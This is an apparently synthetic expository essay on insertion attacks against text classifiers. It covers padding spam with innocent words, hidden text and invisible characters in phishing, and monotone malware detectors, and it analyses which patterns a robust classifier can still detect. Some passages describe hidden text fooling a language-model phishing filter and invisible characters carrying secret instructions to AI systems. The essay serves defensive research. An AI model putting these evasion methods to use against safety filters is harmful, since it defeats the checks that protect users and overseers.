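# Robustness to insertion attacks and the expressivity of text classifiers

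## What insertion attacks are, and the terms needed to reason about them

A text classifier labels a text, for example as spam or legitimate mail, as malware or a harmless program, or as a harmful or ordinary request to a language model. It flags the text when it gives the positive label (spam, malware or harmful). Many people whose texts are flagged want to avoid this, and they can write their texts to evade the classifier. An insertion attack is one of the oldest ways to do so. The attacker adds content to a text without removing anything, and the classifier stops flagging it even though all the harmful content remains.

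Consider a spam filter that scores a message only by adding up the weights of its words, and flags the message when the score reaches a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 4, "free" and "prize" weigh +3 each, and the other words in "claim your free prize today" weigh 0. The message scores 6, so the filter flags it. The spammer then adds words that appear mostly in ordinary mail, such as "meeting" or "Tuesday", which weigh −0.5 each. Four of these words lower the score to 4, which is still high enough to be flagged, but a fifth lowers it to 3.5, and the message gets through. The recipient still reads the same offer, followed by a few stray words.

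To bring a score *s* below a threshold *t* by adding words that each weigh −*w*, the spammer needs more than (*s* − *t*)/*w* of them. Even a message with ten harmful words at +3 each needs only 53 added words, the length of a short paragraph. The designer cannot simply delete the negative weights, because they let through genuine messages, such as one about a school raffle that contains "free" and "prize" among forty words about parking and cake.

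Real spam filters of the early 2000s worked much like this. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a paper from 2005, studied two common designs, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, and both come down to a list of weights and a threshold. In naive Bayes the weight of a word is essentially

log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ],

which is negative for any word that is commoner in legitimate mail than in spam.

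Spammers may add words instead of removing ones like "free" and "prize" because the spam needs those words. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) describes an attacker by a goal, some knowledge of the classifier and a limited ability to change the data. One limit is that the changes must not compromise what the malicious sample does. Removing the link from a phishing email or the malicious code from malware, for example, would defeat its purpose. Additions rarely carry that risk, especially where the recipient never sees them or the computer never runs them. Attackers also substitute characters, as in the "vi@gra" of early spam, and can with more effort rewrite a lure in milder words, so a classifier that resists insertion can still be attacked in other ways.

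### From network monitors to invisible text

The term "insertion attack" comes from network security. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, examined intrusion detection systems, which copy the traffic on a network and search it for signs of an attack. Most of these systems searched for a fixed string, such as "phf", which indicates a known attack on web servers. If an attacker sends packets that the detection system accepts but the target machine rejects, the target can assemble ATTACK while the detection system assembles ATXTACK, and the search fails. Ptacek and Newsham found that all four of the systems they tested, which were among the most popular on the market, were vulnerable. Making a detection system stricter about which packets it accepts reduces insertion but increases what they called "evasion", in which the system rejects a packet that the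 target accepts and so searches a text with pieces missing.

Spam filters were vulnerable to a cruder version, in which the recipient also receives the added text. Early filters relied on telltale words, so spammers broke those words up, as in "f-r-e-e". Bhowmick and Hazarika (2016), in *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering*, describe how spammers then began adding innocent words. In 2002 Paul Graham, whose techniques underlie the SpamBayes filter, doubted that this would help them much. He argued that it takes many innocent words to outweigh a single word like "viagra", and that spammers have no way of finding the most innocent ones (friends' names, terms from work) because they differ from one recipient to the next.

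Lowd and Meek trained both of their filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, set each to flag 10% of legitimate mail, and measured how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because so much spam already contained them. Common English words worked, but it usually took more than a thousand. Words far more frequent in ordinary English than in spam did much better, with 112 enough against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. Those figures assume the attacker uses the best source of words for each filter, though, and the best source for one was the worst for the other. An attacker who could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked needed 29 words against naive Bayes and 9 against maximum entropy, but finding them took more than 60,000 test messages. A shorter search,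 with three to four thousand test messages, raised the numbers to 59 and 20.

So Graham was right about random words but too optimistic about the rest, at least for a filter that serves everybody. Lowd and Meek's filters were of that kind, so their result leaves open how well a filter trained on one person's mail would hold up. Maximum entropy missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes in normal use, but it was easier to beat with test messages because it put larger weights on individual words. Choosing a classifier by accuracy alone can therefore mean choosing the one that is easier to attack. Frequent retraining was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found to work. The attacks cut the amount of blocked spam by between 63% and nearly 100%, and retraining on attacked messages restored it almost completely. The remedy lasts only until spammers find new words, and Lowd and Meek acknowledged that they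 were hoping the filter would adapt faster than the spammers.

Malware authors do the same with files. They add strings or blocks of bytes from harmless software. These additions never run, so the program still works, but a detector that scores the whole file has more harmless content to weigh against the rest.

Email senders can even insert text that the filter receives but the recipient never sees, by using formatting code to shrink it, match its colour to the background or move it off the page. In *Exploring Content Concealment in Email*, Betts, Biddle and colleagues (2024) compared the words in the source of 984 spam emails from 2003 to 2018 with the words legible in a picture of each email, and found concealed content in 370. Senders had hidden a block of text in 214 of these, broken up suspicious words with hidden characters in 186, and interrupted a phrase with hidden words in 23 (some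 emails combined methods). The researchers chose the sample to cover every year and every degree of mismatch between the two sets of words, so it shows how varied the practice was but not how common.

*Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a better source on how often attackers use each trick. Of 386 phishing emails that people in France reported in 2024, 15.3% contained hidden text that was meaningful and harmless, such as news articles or Wikipedia passages, 15.1% contained long hidden random strings, and 4.2% split words with invisible formatting tags. The most common trick, at 47%, was to put the message into an image, which is not an insertion.

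Reports from 2026 suggest that insertion attacks on email filters are thriving. In *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026), Barracuda, which sells email filters, reports its own count of more than a million phishing emails since April in a single retail-themed campaign. The emails contained hidden stories and notes, full of words like "puppy" and "training", which diluted the effect of "rewards" and "expires". Barracuda also describes hidden text that interrupts the phrase "Your password expired", so that a search for the phrase finds nothing. Microsoft (2026) was searching for invisible characters that carry secret instructions to AI systems, but instead found finance-themed phishing, which rose sharply on 9 February. The characters were inside common financial keywords, according to the researchers' account in ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling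 for mass phishing campaigns*. One of those keywords was "funding", and The Next Web's *An AI hacking trick is now being used* reports that the campaign sent as many as 2.37 million messages a weekday but failed.

Insertion attacks can also fool language models used as filters. *Too salty to handle*, by Cisco's security research group Talos, describes a phishing email about an expiring password. Talos gave the email's source to GPT-4o mini, a small language model, which labelled it a request for action. After Talos hid a little extra text in the message, the model labelled it "Schedule Meeting". This is one chosen example and gives no failure rate.

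Talos recommends stripping out invisible text before classification, which deals with much of this problem. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did the same before analysing 2.9 million phishing emails, on the grounds that such emails routinely contain invisible text. But stripping doesn't remove a visible paragraph at the foot of a message, and Lowd and Meek had already pointed out that an attacker can work good words into plausible prose.

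### Tokens, substrings and subsequences

The hidden stories in these emails dilute a score, while the characters inserted in "funding" break a pattern. A precise definition of a pattern helps distinguish these two effects.

A token is the smallest unit of text that a classifier processes, which may be a word, a piece of a word or a byte. With words as tokens, "claim your free prize today" has five. A substring is a run of consecutive tokens, such as "free prize". A subsequence keeps the tokens in order but allows gaps, so every substring is also a subsequence. "Claim prize" is a subsequence of the message but not a substring, and "prize claim" is neither because it reverses the order.

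Inserting one word gives "claim your free garden prize today". This breaks the substring "free prize" but keeps the subsequence "free … prize", which no further insertion can remove. One text can be produced from another by insertion exactly when the original is a subsequence of the result. Insertion therefore preserves every subsequence, but it can destroy any substring of two or more tokens. It can also create new patterns. For example, a long newsletter can contain the subsequence "free … prize" because "free" appears on its first page and "prize" on its last.

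What counts as an insertion depends on the choice of token. When a spammer puts an invisible character into "funding", a character-level classifier receives the same seven letters plus one extra character. A word-level classifier instead receives one or two unfamiliar words in place of "funding", so for that classifier the attack has removed a token. A guarantee about inserted words can therefore be sound and still not protect against this attack.

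### Sum, mean and maximum

Most classifiers compute something for each part of a text and then combine the results into one, a step called pooling. The counting filter pools by sum. It could as well take the mean of the word scores, or the largest of them. The same message under all three, before and after the addition of five words:

| Text | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "claim your free prize today" | 6 | 1.2 | 3 |
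| the same, plus five words at 0 | 6 | 0.6 | 3 |
| the same, plus five words at −0.5 | 3.5 | 0.35 | 3 |

Each kind of pooling needs its own threshold. The sum falls only when the added words have negative weights. The mean falls even when the added words have zero weight, because the same 6 points are now spread over ten words. With a threshold of 1, two neutral words would be enough to hide the message. The maximum cannot fall, because all the old scores are still present.

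Some malware detectors rely on this protection, but taking the maximum discards the information that two suspicious words occurred together. A message about "a free afternoon" therefore gets a maximum of 3, the same as the spam. The protection also requires that insertions leave the score of each part unchanged. If the parts are pairs of neighbouring words and the pair "free prize" carries the high score, inserting one word between them removes that pair and lowers the maximum. The same can happen in a neural network that computes each token's vector from the tokens around it before pooling.

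An early defence nevertheless used larger parts. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) summarises work that split each email into segments and trained the filter on the collection of segments. This filter reportedly withstood good-word attacks better than the usual filters. The approach is attractive because a harmless segment need not offset a harmful one.

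### A classifier as a set of texts

A classifier answers yes or no for every possible text, so we can describe it by the set of texts it flags, however it computes the answer. The counting filter flags the texts whose weights add up to 4 or more. A search for the phrase "free prize" flags the texts that contain that phrase as a substring. A type of classifier can represent a set if some choice of its weights makes it flag exactly the texts in that set. We can often prove which sets a type of classifier can represent.

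Two separate things can prevent a designer from flagging exactly the set of texts they want. One is robustness. If every flag is to survive every insertion, the flagged set must be insertion-closed, which means that adding tokens to any text in the set always produces another text in the set. The set of texts with the substring "free prize" is not insertion-closed, because it contains "free prize" but not "free garden prize". A one-line string search picks out this set exactly. But no program of any size can do that and also keep all its flags under insertion, because it would have to leave "free garden prize" unflagged to match the set and flag it to be robust.

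The other obstacle is the architecture, the fixed form of the computation whose weights training adjusts. For example, inserting words never removes a text from the set of texts in which "free" comes somewhere before "prize", so robustness doesn't prevent a classifier from recognizing this set exactly. The counting filter can't do so with any weights, because a sum ignores order and gives "free prize" and "prize free" the same score, though only "free prize" belongs to the set. A program that goes through the text from left to right and stores one bit, for whether "free" has appeared yet, can. Changing the architecture can therefore solve the problem with word order, but not the one with the exact phrase, where the designer has to give up either recognizing the exact set or guaranteeing robustness to insertions.

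## Choosing which insertions to resist, and what each choice leaves detectable

A classifier guaranteed to resist every insertion at every position cannot detect the exact phrase "free prize". Many attackers are more limited in what they can insert or where, and a designer who guards against fewer insertions can keep more patterns detectable. The designer therefore has to choose which insertions the guarantee should cover, then work out which patterns the classifier can still detect.

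### Why only the flags need to survive

No useful classifier can resist every insertion. Any text can be built by inserting tokens one at a time into the empty text, so if insertions never changed the verdict, every text would get the same verdict as the empty one, and the classifier would flag either everything or nothing.

The useful requirement is one-sided. If the classifier flags a text, it must also flag anything the attacker can make from that text by insertion. An unflagged text may still become flagged, as it should when somebody adds a phishing link to a harmless note. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) justified a similar asymmetry by attackers' incentives. Malware authors want their programs to pass as harmless, and there is less incentive to make harmless programs look malicious. Some incentive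 remains, however, and a one-sided guarantee does not protect against someone who posts spam words under a rival's article to get the page blocked.

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, turned the demand into a definition. Write P ≤ P′ when the attacker's permitted changes can turn program P into program P′. Let φ(P) be the features that the detector extracts from P, *f* the function that scores them, and τ the threshold. The detector is robust if, whenever P ≤ P′,

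f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ.

The definition sets no limit on the size of the change. Such limits make sense for images, where a person would notice a large change, but nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious program, so its author can add as many as necessary. An attacker can likewise add any amount of text that the recipient never sees. The definition also applies when P is a text and ≤ is any chosen kind of insertion.

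A detector whose score never falls under the permitted changes meets this definition. Gimenez and colleagues also argue the converse, that every robust detector is monotone (its output never falls) once its features have been suitably processed. This is right for the verdict, which never drops from "flag" to "no flag", but the score can still fall. With a threshold of 4, it could drop from 9 to 7 after an insertion and the detector would still be robust. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, therefore treat a score that never falls as a stronger property than a flag that survives.

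### Adding text at the ends

Some attackers can only append text, like a malware author who pads the end of a file. Brzozowski, Jirásková and Li (2009), in *Quotient Complexity of Ideal Languages*, call a set of texts a "right ideal" if appending anything to a text in the set produces a text that is also in the set. A designer can build one by choosing any collection of openings and flagging every text that begins with one of them. Every right ideal can be built this way, because it can serve as its own collection of openings. The designer can choose the openings by any property, including counts, proportions, exact phrases and the absence of a word.

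Suppose the counting filter from the raffle example keeps a running total from left to right and permanently flags a message once the total reaches 4. In "claim your free prize today", the total reaches 6 at the fourth word, so the message stays flagged however many words like "meeting" and "Tuesday" are added after that. The drawback is that the filter also flags a genuine message if "free" and "prize" come early, even if the rest of the message is about parking and cake.

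A spammer who can also prepend text gets past this filter easily. If five words scoring −0.5 each come before the message, the running total is −2.5 when the message begins and never rises above 3.5. The designer can respond by flagging any message in which some run of consecutive words totals at least 4. The run "free prize" still totals 6, regardless of what comes before or after it.

This repair is an example of a general rule. When the attacker can add text at both ends, the sets that survive are exactly those the designer can define by a list of substrings, flagging every text that contains at least one of them. Every surviving set can be defined this way, using all its members as the list, because any text that contains a member can be made by adding text to the ends of that member and so must also be in the set.

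The list can be infinite. For example, any number of neutral words can come between "free" and "prize", and every such run totals 6. *MLRegTest* (van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 1,800 artificial languages for testing sequence classifiers, puts finite lists of substrings in a separate class. A program can check a text against a finite list by sliding a window as wide as the longest substring along the text. If the list is infinite, there may be no window wide enough.

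The classifier can no longer use features that depend on position or on the whole text. For example, it cannot require that a message open with "Dear customer", lack an unsubscribe link, or consist of at least 5% suspicious words. It can still detect exact phrases, so this guarantee is useful when inserting anything into the harmful part stops it from working. A web link with an extra letter leads somewhere else, and a machine instruction with an extra byte usually does something else. The guarantee is less useful against an offer of a free prize, which still works with a few extra words inside it.

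### Adding whole sentences or log lines

Many attackers add content in blocks, as the spammers in Betts and colleagues' sample often did. Suppose that a text consists of sentences, and that the attacker can insert new sentences anywhere but can't alter the existing ones. A classifier that resists these insertions can use any pattern within a single sentence, including exact phrases and the absence of words. For example, it can flag every text with a sentence that contains "password expired" and doesn't contain "not". The only relation between sentences it can use is their order. It can check for a threat followed somewhere later by a demand for money, but it can't require the two sentences to be adjacent.

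The assumption fits some data very well, such as execution logs, the line-by-line records of what a program does as it runs. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* proposes detectors for these logs. Adding lines to a log can raise a detector's estimated probability of malware but never lower it. A malicious program can add lines by performing extra, harmless actions, but it can't insert one line into the middle of another. Because the log grows as the program runs, the same property also keeps the detector from withdrawing an alarm.

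Herzog and colleagues studied Android apps. Their detector represents each app as an unordered set of strings, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls. Their attacker takes working pieces of code from harmless apps and inserts them into a malicious one, which adds strings without removing any. They acknowledge that real attackers can also remove or disguise features, but leave this out of scope.

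A designer can easily choose the wrong unit. Incer and colleagues started from an earlier detector that used n-grams of Windows function calls, meaning runs of *n* consecutive calls. They dropped these features because they suspected that an attacker could change the runs by inserting calls with no effect. A single call would have been a sound unit against this attacker, but a run spans several units.

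In ordinary prose, it isn't safe to assume that sentences stay intact, because a spammer can add a word inside a sentence, or a full stop that makes the program split it in two. A guarantee that relies on this assumption covers the hidden stories that Barracuda found in phishing emails, but not the hidden text that interrupted "Your password expired".

### Adding tokens anywhere

If the attacker can add any token at any position, the classifier can no longer rely on exact phrases, only on subsequences such as "free … prize". Limiting the gap between the words makes the classifier vulnerable again. If it flags "free" and "prize" only when at most ten words separate them, the attacker can evade it by inserting eleven words between them. *Combinatorial Algorithms for Subsequence Matching* (Kosche, Koß and colleagues, 2022) surveys algorithms for patterns with such limits and points out that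 a match spread over a very long stretch of text may not mean much. This is a good reason to limit the gap when nobody is attacking.

Brzozowski and colleagues call the insertion-closed sets "all-sided ideals". They are more commonly called shuffle ideals, because shuffling two texts means interleaving them without changing the order within either. These sets are much simpler than their definition suggests. In 1952 Graham Higman proved that in any infinite sequence of texts over a finite vocabulary, some text is a subsequence of a later one.

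Suppose we start with a text that a robust classifier flags and delete tokens one at a time, for as long as the classifier still flags what remains. We end with a minimal text, which the classifier would no longer flag if we deleted any other token. No minimal text can be a subsequence of another, because the longer one could then lose a token and still be flagged. By Higman's lemma, there are therefore only finitely many minimal texts. The classifier flags a text exactly when the text contains one of them as a subsequence.

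So every classifier that still flags a flagged text after any insertion gives the same verdicts as a finite list of rules of the form "contains *a*₁, then *a*₂, ..., then *a*ₙ". This holds for both a word search and a neural network with billions of parameters. For example, setting all the counting filter's negative weights to zero makes it robust to added words. With "free" and "prize" at +3 and a threshold of 4, the filter then flags exactly the texts that match at least one of four patterns: "free … free", "free … prize", "prize … free" and "prize … prize".

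The usual proof of the lemma, by Crispin Nash-Williams, assumes the lemma is false. An infinite sequence of texts is called bad if no text in it is a subsequence of a later one. If bad sequences exist, we can build one by choosing the shortest text that can begin a bad sequence, then the shortest that can follow it in one, and so on. None of these texts is empty, because the empty text is a subsequence of every text. The vocabulary is finite, so infinitely many of the texts begin with the same token, say "free". We then make a second sequence by keeping the texts before the first "free" text, dropping all later texts that don't begin with "free", and removing the initial "free" from those that do.

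This second sequence has a shorter text where the first "free" text stood. If the sequence were bad, the construction would have chosen that shorter text, so some text in the sequence must be a subsequence of a later one. The earlier text is still a subsequence if we put the missing "free" back at the front of the later text or of both texts. The original sequence therefore also contained such a pair, contradicting the assumption that it was bad.

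The lemma depends on a finite vocabulary, such as bytes or word pieces. The set of possible sentences is infinite, so a classifier that resists only inserted sentences may not be describable by a finite list. The strings in Android apps are similarly open-ended. In Herzog and colleagues' data, 85% of the distinct strings from the test period never occurred in the training year.

Combining robust rules with "and" or "or" gives another robust rule because, as Brzozowski and colleagues note, unions and intersections of shuffle ideals are again shuffle ideals. For example, a text satisfies "contains 'free … prize' and also 'click'" if it contains at least one of three patterns, which differ in where "click" stands. The complement of a shuffle ideal, however, is generally not a shuffle ideal. Allowing "not" as well gives a larger family, the piecewise testable languages, which Imre Simon characterised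 in 1975. A classifier can decide membership in any of these languages by tracking which short subsequences occur. One of them is the set of texts that mention a prize and contain no unsubscribe link. Inserting a link takes a text out of this set, so a classifier can represent the rule but cannot make it robust.

### Why the list can be too long to use

A finite list of scattered patterns can still be very long. Suppose a filter has 1,000 suspicious words and flags any message containing at least three of them, counting repeats. A program can do this in a few lines, but the equivalent list has 1,000³ entries, or a billion, because every ordered choice of three words, repeats included, is a minimal text. The list is useful for working out what a robust classifier can do, but it is often impractical for building one.

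Higman's proof doesn't bound the length of the list, because it derives a contradiction without constructing the list. *Generalized Post Embedding Problems* (2011) explains that Higman's lemma is often called "non-effective" for this reason, and that bad sequences have no maximum length unless something restricts how fast their texts grow. For sequences with such a restriction, *Multiply-Recursive Upper Bounds with Higman's Lemma* (Schmitz and Schnoebelen, 2011) derives tight bounds, which can grow faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

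Compact finite automata don't always solve the problem. A finite automaton reads a text once, from left to right, and keeps track only of which of finitely many states it is in. For a single pattern of *n* tokens, *Subsequence Matching and Analysis Problems for Formal Languages* (Fazekas, Koß and colleagues, 2024) constructs one with *n* + 1 states, which count how much of the pattern has appeared so far. Large families of patterns are harder. *State Complexity of Pattern Matching in Regular Languages* (2018) cites Alexander Okhotin's result that when an automaton with *m* states recognises the patterns themselves, an automaton for all texts that contain one of them as a subsequence may need 2^(m−2) + 1 states, which is more than a billion for *m* = 32.

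Repairing a requirement that isn't insertion-closed can have the same effect. The designer can enlarge it to its upward closure, which adds every text that contains a member as a subsequence, or shrink it to its upward interior, which keeps only the texts that stay in the set whatever anyone inserts. For the rule "mentions a prize and contains no unsubscribe link", the closure is every text that mentions a prize, and the interior is empty. *On the state complexity of closures and interiors of regular languages (2014)* proves that the automaton for the interior can be doubly exponentially larger than the original, at least when the vocabulary can grow as well.

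Recovering the list by testing the classifier can also be hard for an outsider. Mousawi, San Pietro and Zilles (2026), in *Learning Shuffle Ideals with Membership Queries and Contrastive Examples*, study a learner who can submit any text and find out whether it belongs to the set. The learner can easily find one pattern by deleting tokens from a flagged text as described above, which takes at most 20,100 tests for a 200-word message. If the list is known to have exactly two patterns, the learner can recover both with a reasonable number of tests, but if it has exactly three, the number of tests can be exponential.

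Their proof uses a family of lists with three patterns each. One pattern is the letter *a* sixteen times, another is the letter *b* sixteen times, and the third is one of the 155,117,520 arrangements of fifteen *a*'s and fifteen *b*'s. A test text with sixteen of either letter gets flagged anyway, so it gives no information about the third pattern. A text with at most fifteen of each can contain only one of the arrangements, so each test rules out at most one candidate. Mousawi and colleagues show that if the learner doesn't know how many patterns there are, no finite number of tests can distinguish a list of one pattern from a list with a second, longer pattern that none of the tests contained.

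Learning from labelled examples can be hard even when the rule is a single pattern. Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues (2013), in *On the Learnability of Shuffle Ideals*, proved that an efficient learning method that works for every distribution of examples would break the RSA cryptosystem. They did find an efficient method for uniformly random strings. *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions (2025)* adds that the cryptographic result needs a large enough alphabet and no longer applies once the learner can choose texts to test. These are worst-case results, and ordinary mail may be much easier to learn from than the distributions in the proofs. But they show that training isn't guaranteed to find a short robust rule even when one exists.

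### Scores and unordered features

Most classifiers produce a score, and the designer sets the threshold afterwards. A designer who expects to adjust the threshold later needs the score to be insertion-monotone, meaning that inserting content never lowers it. Robustness at one threshold is not enough, because an insertion that lowers a text's score from 7 to 5 leaves it flagged at a threshold of 4 but not at 6. A score is insertion-monotone exactly when the texts at or above each threshold form an insertion-closed set, so each threshold has its own finite list.

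The features can break the property before any scoring begins. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of byte histograms, which record each byte value's share of a file's readable text. An attacker who can only add strings can still lower one byte's share by adding strings made of other bytes, although this can't lower the raw count of that byte.

The argument is simpler when order does not matter, as in the Android detectors. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and the attacker can turn zeros into ones. A robust verdict is then a monotone Boolean function, meaning that changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. The designer can always write such a function with "and" and "or" but no "not", by listing the minimal sets of features that trigger a flag. No lemma is needed to show that this list is finite, since there are only finitely many sets of features.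 It can still be long, however, and the rule "any ten of these twenty features" has 184,756 minimal sets.

The ban on "not" applies only to features that the attacker can add. Incer and colleagues kept the features of their detector that were hard for an attacker to change, or easy to change in only one direction, and dropped those that an attacker could set at will. This left 8 of the 13 feature categories. A valid digital signature from a trusted company is easy to remove but hard to obtain, so a detector can safely treat it as evidence that a program is harmless. A mail filter could also let a message through because its sender is in the recipient's address book, provided that the sender can't forge the address. But a filter that resists insertions can't let a message through because of words that a spammer could add.

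Incer and colleagues also found that an attacker could easily replace a static import (a library function the file declares in advance) with a dynamic one, which the program loads as it runs. They merged the two into one feature, so the swap no longer changes that feature. Defining a feature more broadly can thus protect against simple substitutions as well as additions.

### Looking for violating pairs

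A designer can often tell before training a model that no robust classifier can meet a requirement. The required function gives the correct verdict for every text, whether or not any model can compute it. A violating pair is a text that the required function flags and a longer text, made from the first by permitted insertions, that it doesn't flag. Any robust classifier gets at least one of the two wrong. If there are no violating pairs, the set of texts that the required function flags is closed under the permitted insertions, and robustness doesn't prevent a classifier from meeting the requirement exactly.

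To check a candidate pair for insertion anywhere, a designer can scan the longer text once from left to right, ticking off the tokens of the shorter one in order. Kosche and colleagues note that this takes time proportional to the length of the longer text. The designer can run this check on labelled data, comparing every flagged text with every longer unflagged one. If the check finds a pair and both labels are correct, no classifier that resists insertion anywhere can compute the required function. Finding no pair doesn't prove that such a classifier exists, because the required function also covers texts that nobody has collected.

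If the tokens are words, a rule that flags every text containing "bomb" has no violating pair for any of the four attackers, because inserting words leaves "bomb" in the text. If the tokens are characters, "bomb" and "bring some bread" are a violating pair, because the letters b, o, m and b appear in that order in the second text. A character-level classifier that flags "bomb" and resists all insertions therefore has to flag "bring some bread" too. A word-level guarantee avoids this, but doesn't cover an invisible character inserted inside the word.

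A check for a banned phrase is robust if the attacker can add text only at the ends, or only between sentences. If the attacker can insert text anywhere, "free prize" and "feel free to collect the prize your daughter won" are a violating pair, and every exact phrase of two or more words has the same problem.

Negation is a problem even when a classifier only has to resist weaker attackers. Putting "do not" in front of "write a threat to my neighbour" makes the request harmless, but a classifier that flags the original and resists prepending must flag both versions. If the guarantee covers only the insertion of whole sentences, the classifier may take "do not" into account because it falls inside the sentence. Appended words can also make a request harmless without negating it. Adding "process in Linux" to "how do I kill a child" turns an alarming question into a routine one about computing.

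A warning that quotes a scam is harder still. A bank may warn its customers that scammers write "Your account is locked, confirm your password here", and tell them never to reply. The warning contains the scam message word for word, and the text added before and after it can be complete sentences. The message and the warning are therefore a violating pair when the attacker can add text at both ends, between sentences or anywhere. If the bank quotes the scam first and explains afterwards, they are a violating pair for appending as well. The designer could remove the violating pair by changing the required function so that such warnings are flagged, but then the bank's customers don't get the warning.

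An insertion attack adds words that stop the classifier from flagging a text but leave the text harmful. In a violating pair, the added words make the text harmless. A guarantee for every insertion of a given kind covers both cases. Restricting the guarantee to insertions that leave the harm intact would solve the problem in theory, but deciding which insertions those are is the same judgement the classifier is supposed to make.

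Malware detection largely avoids this difficulty. The attackers that Herzog and colleagues consider add code while preserving the app's malicious behavior, and an app that steals passwords is still harmful if it also contains a working calculator. In natural language, however, adding two words can reverse a request. Success with monotone malware detectors is therefore weak evidence that the same approach will work for text, unless no surrounding words can excuse the harmful content.

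The choice of attacker determines which patterns a robust classifier can still use:

| What the attacker can add | Patterns that survive | Patterns that are lost |
|---|---|---|
| Text at the end | Any property of some opening stretch, including counts, exact phrases and absences | Properties of the ending or the whole text, such as "no unsubscribe link anywhere" |
| Text at the beginning and the end | Any set of substrings, finite or infinite | Position in the text, as well as totals, proportions and absences over the whole text |
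| Whole units, such as sentences or log lines | Any pattern inside one unit, and units of given kinds in a given order | Neighbouring units, and the absence of a unit |
| Tokens anywhere | A finite list of subsequences, if the vocabulary is finite | Exact phrases of two or more tokens, limits on gaps, and every condition that an added token can undo |

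## Why an exact phrase cannot be detected robustly, and what the nearest rule costs

If attackers can insert tokens anywhere, a filter that must still flag a text after any insertions cannot flag only texts containing the exact phrase "free prize". The designer can either flag looser matches too, which causes false alarms, or guarantee robustness only against a limited number of insertions. The size of either drawback depends mainly on the length of the phrase, the length of the texts and the size of the vocabulary.

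### One insertion is enough

The "free garden prize" example generalises to any three different tokens *a*, *b* and *c*. If the score *s* is insertion-monotone, then s(acb) ≥ s(ab), so any threshold low enough to flag "ab" also flags "acb", in which *a* and *b* are no longer adjacent.

Randomizing the classifier's output doesn't help. If a classifier flags each text with some probability, and insertions never lower that probability, then its chance of missing "ab" and its chance of wrongly flagging "acb" add up to at least 100%.

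Any text that a robust classifier flags can be turned into a false alarm by inserting a separator, a token that isn't in the phrase, between every two neighbouring tokens. With "and" as the separator, "claim your free prize today" becomes "claim and your and free and prize and today". Any two neighbouring tokens now include "and", so the text can't contain "free prize" or any other phrase of two or more tokens without "and" in it. The classifier must still flag the text because it is robust to insertions. A robust rule with no false alarms therefore flags nothing.

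The exception is a vocabulary with only two tokens, *a* and *b*. If a text has a *b* anywhere after an *a*, it must switch from *a* to *b* somewhere between them, so it contains an *a* directly before a *b*. "*a* directly before *b*" and "*a* somewhere before *b*" therefore describe the same texts, and a robust classifier can detect the phrase *ab* exactly.

The exception covers only "ab" and "ba". Inserting *b* into "aa" gives "aba", which breaks the phrase. *The Learning and Communication Complexity of Subsequence Containment* (DiCicco and Reichman, 2023) shows that, over a two-letter alphabet, the number of strings of a given length that contain a given subsequence depends only on the subsequence's length. For a phrase of *m* letters, exactly *m* + 2 strings of *m* + 1 letters contain it as a subsequence. At most four of those contain it as a substring, because the extra letter must come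 first or last. So for any phrase of three or more letters, some single insertion breaks the phrase. A researcher who tests whether a robust classifier can detect "ab" in strings over a two-letter alphabet could wrongly conclude that it can detect adjacent tokens in general.

### The nearest rule that misses nothing

A designer who wants to catch every text with the phrase, and to keep those flags under insertion, needs the robust rule with the fewest extra flags. Let f(x) be the original verdict on a text *x*, with 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise, and define

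g(x) = max f(y), over all subsequences y of x.

*g* flags a text if deleting zero or more of its tokens leaves a text that *f* flags. The set of texts that *g* flags is the upward closure of the set that *f* flags.

This rule flags everything *f* flags, because every text is a subsequence of itself. It is also insertion-monotone, because an insertion keeps all the old subsequences and may add new ones, and the maximum over a larger collection can't be smaller. Any insertion-monotone rule *h* that flags everything *f* flags must have all of *g*'s false alarms. If *y* is a subsequence of *x*, then h(x) ≥ h(y) ≥ f(y), and taking the maximum over all such *y* gives h(x) ≥ g(x). The same argument works if *f* is a numerical score.

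If *f* searches for the phrase "free prize", *g* flags every text in which "prize" appears anywhere after "free". A program can check this in one pass. For other rules, *g* may be impossible to compute in practice. A text of 200 different tokens has 2²⁰⁰ subsequences, and if *f* is a neural network, there may be no way to avoid running it on all of them. Erase-and-check, a defence for language models, tries only a limited number of deletions.

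If *f* is a finite automaton, *On the state complexity of closures and interiors of regular languages* gives a simple construction of its closure. The designer gives every state a loop that reads any token, so that the automaton can skip whatever the attacker added. This adds no states, but the automaton has to guess which tokens to skip. An equivalent automaton that doesn't guess can need the billion states mentioned earlier. For example, take a vocabulary of 30 tokens and a rule that flags only two-token texts in which both tokens are the same. Its closure flags every text in which any token occurs twice, so an automaton that doesn't guess needs a separate state for every set of tokens that may already have appeared. An ordinary program can store the same information in 30 bits, so the problem is easier in practice than the number of states suggests.

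Taking the closure also spreads the mistakes of *f* to longer texts. Suppose a trained spam classifier wrongly flags the two-word text "Tuesday invoice". Nobody sends that message, so the mistake does no harm under *f*. But *g* flags every text in which "invoice" comes somewhere after "Tuesday". Designers should therefore check a trained classifier's outputs on very short texts before using its closure.

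### How often the nearest rule is wrong

Scattered patterns occur by chance much more often than exact phrases. In *Hidden Word Statistics*, Flajolet, Szpankowski and Vallée point out that "date" occurs four times as a subsequence of "hidden pattern" but never as a substring.

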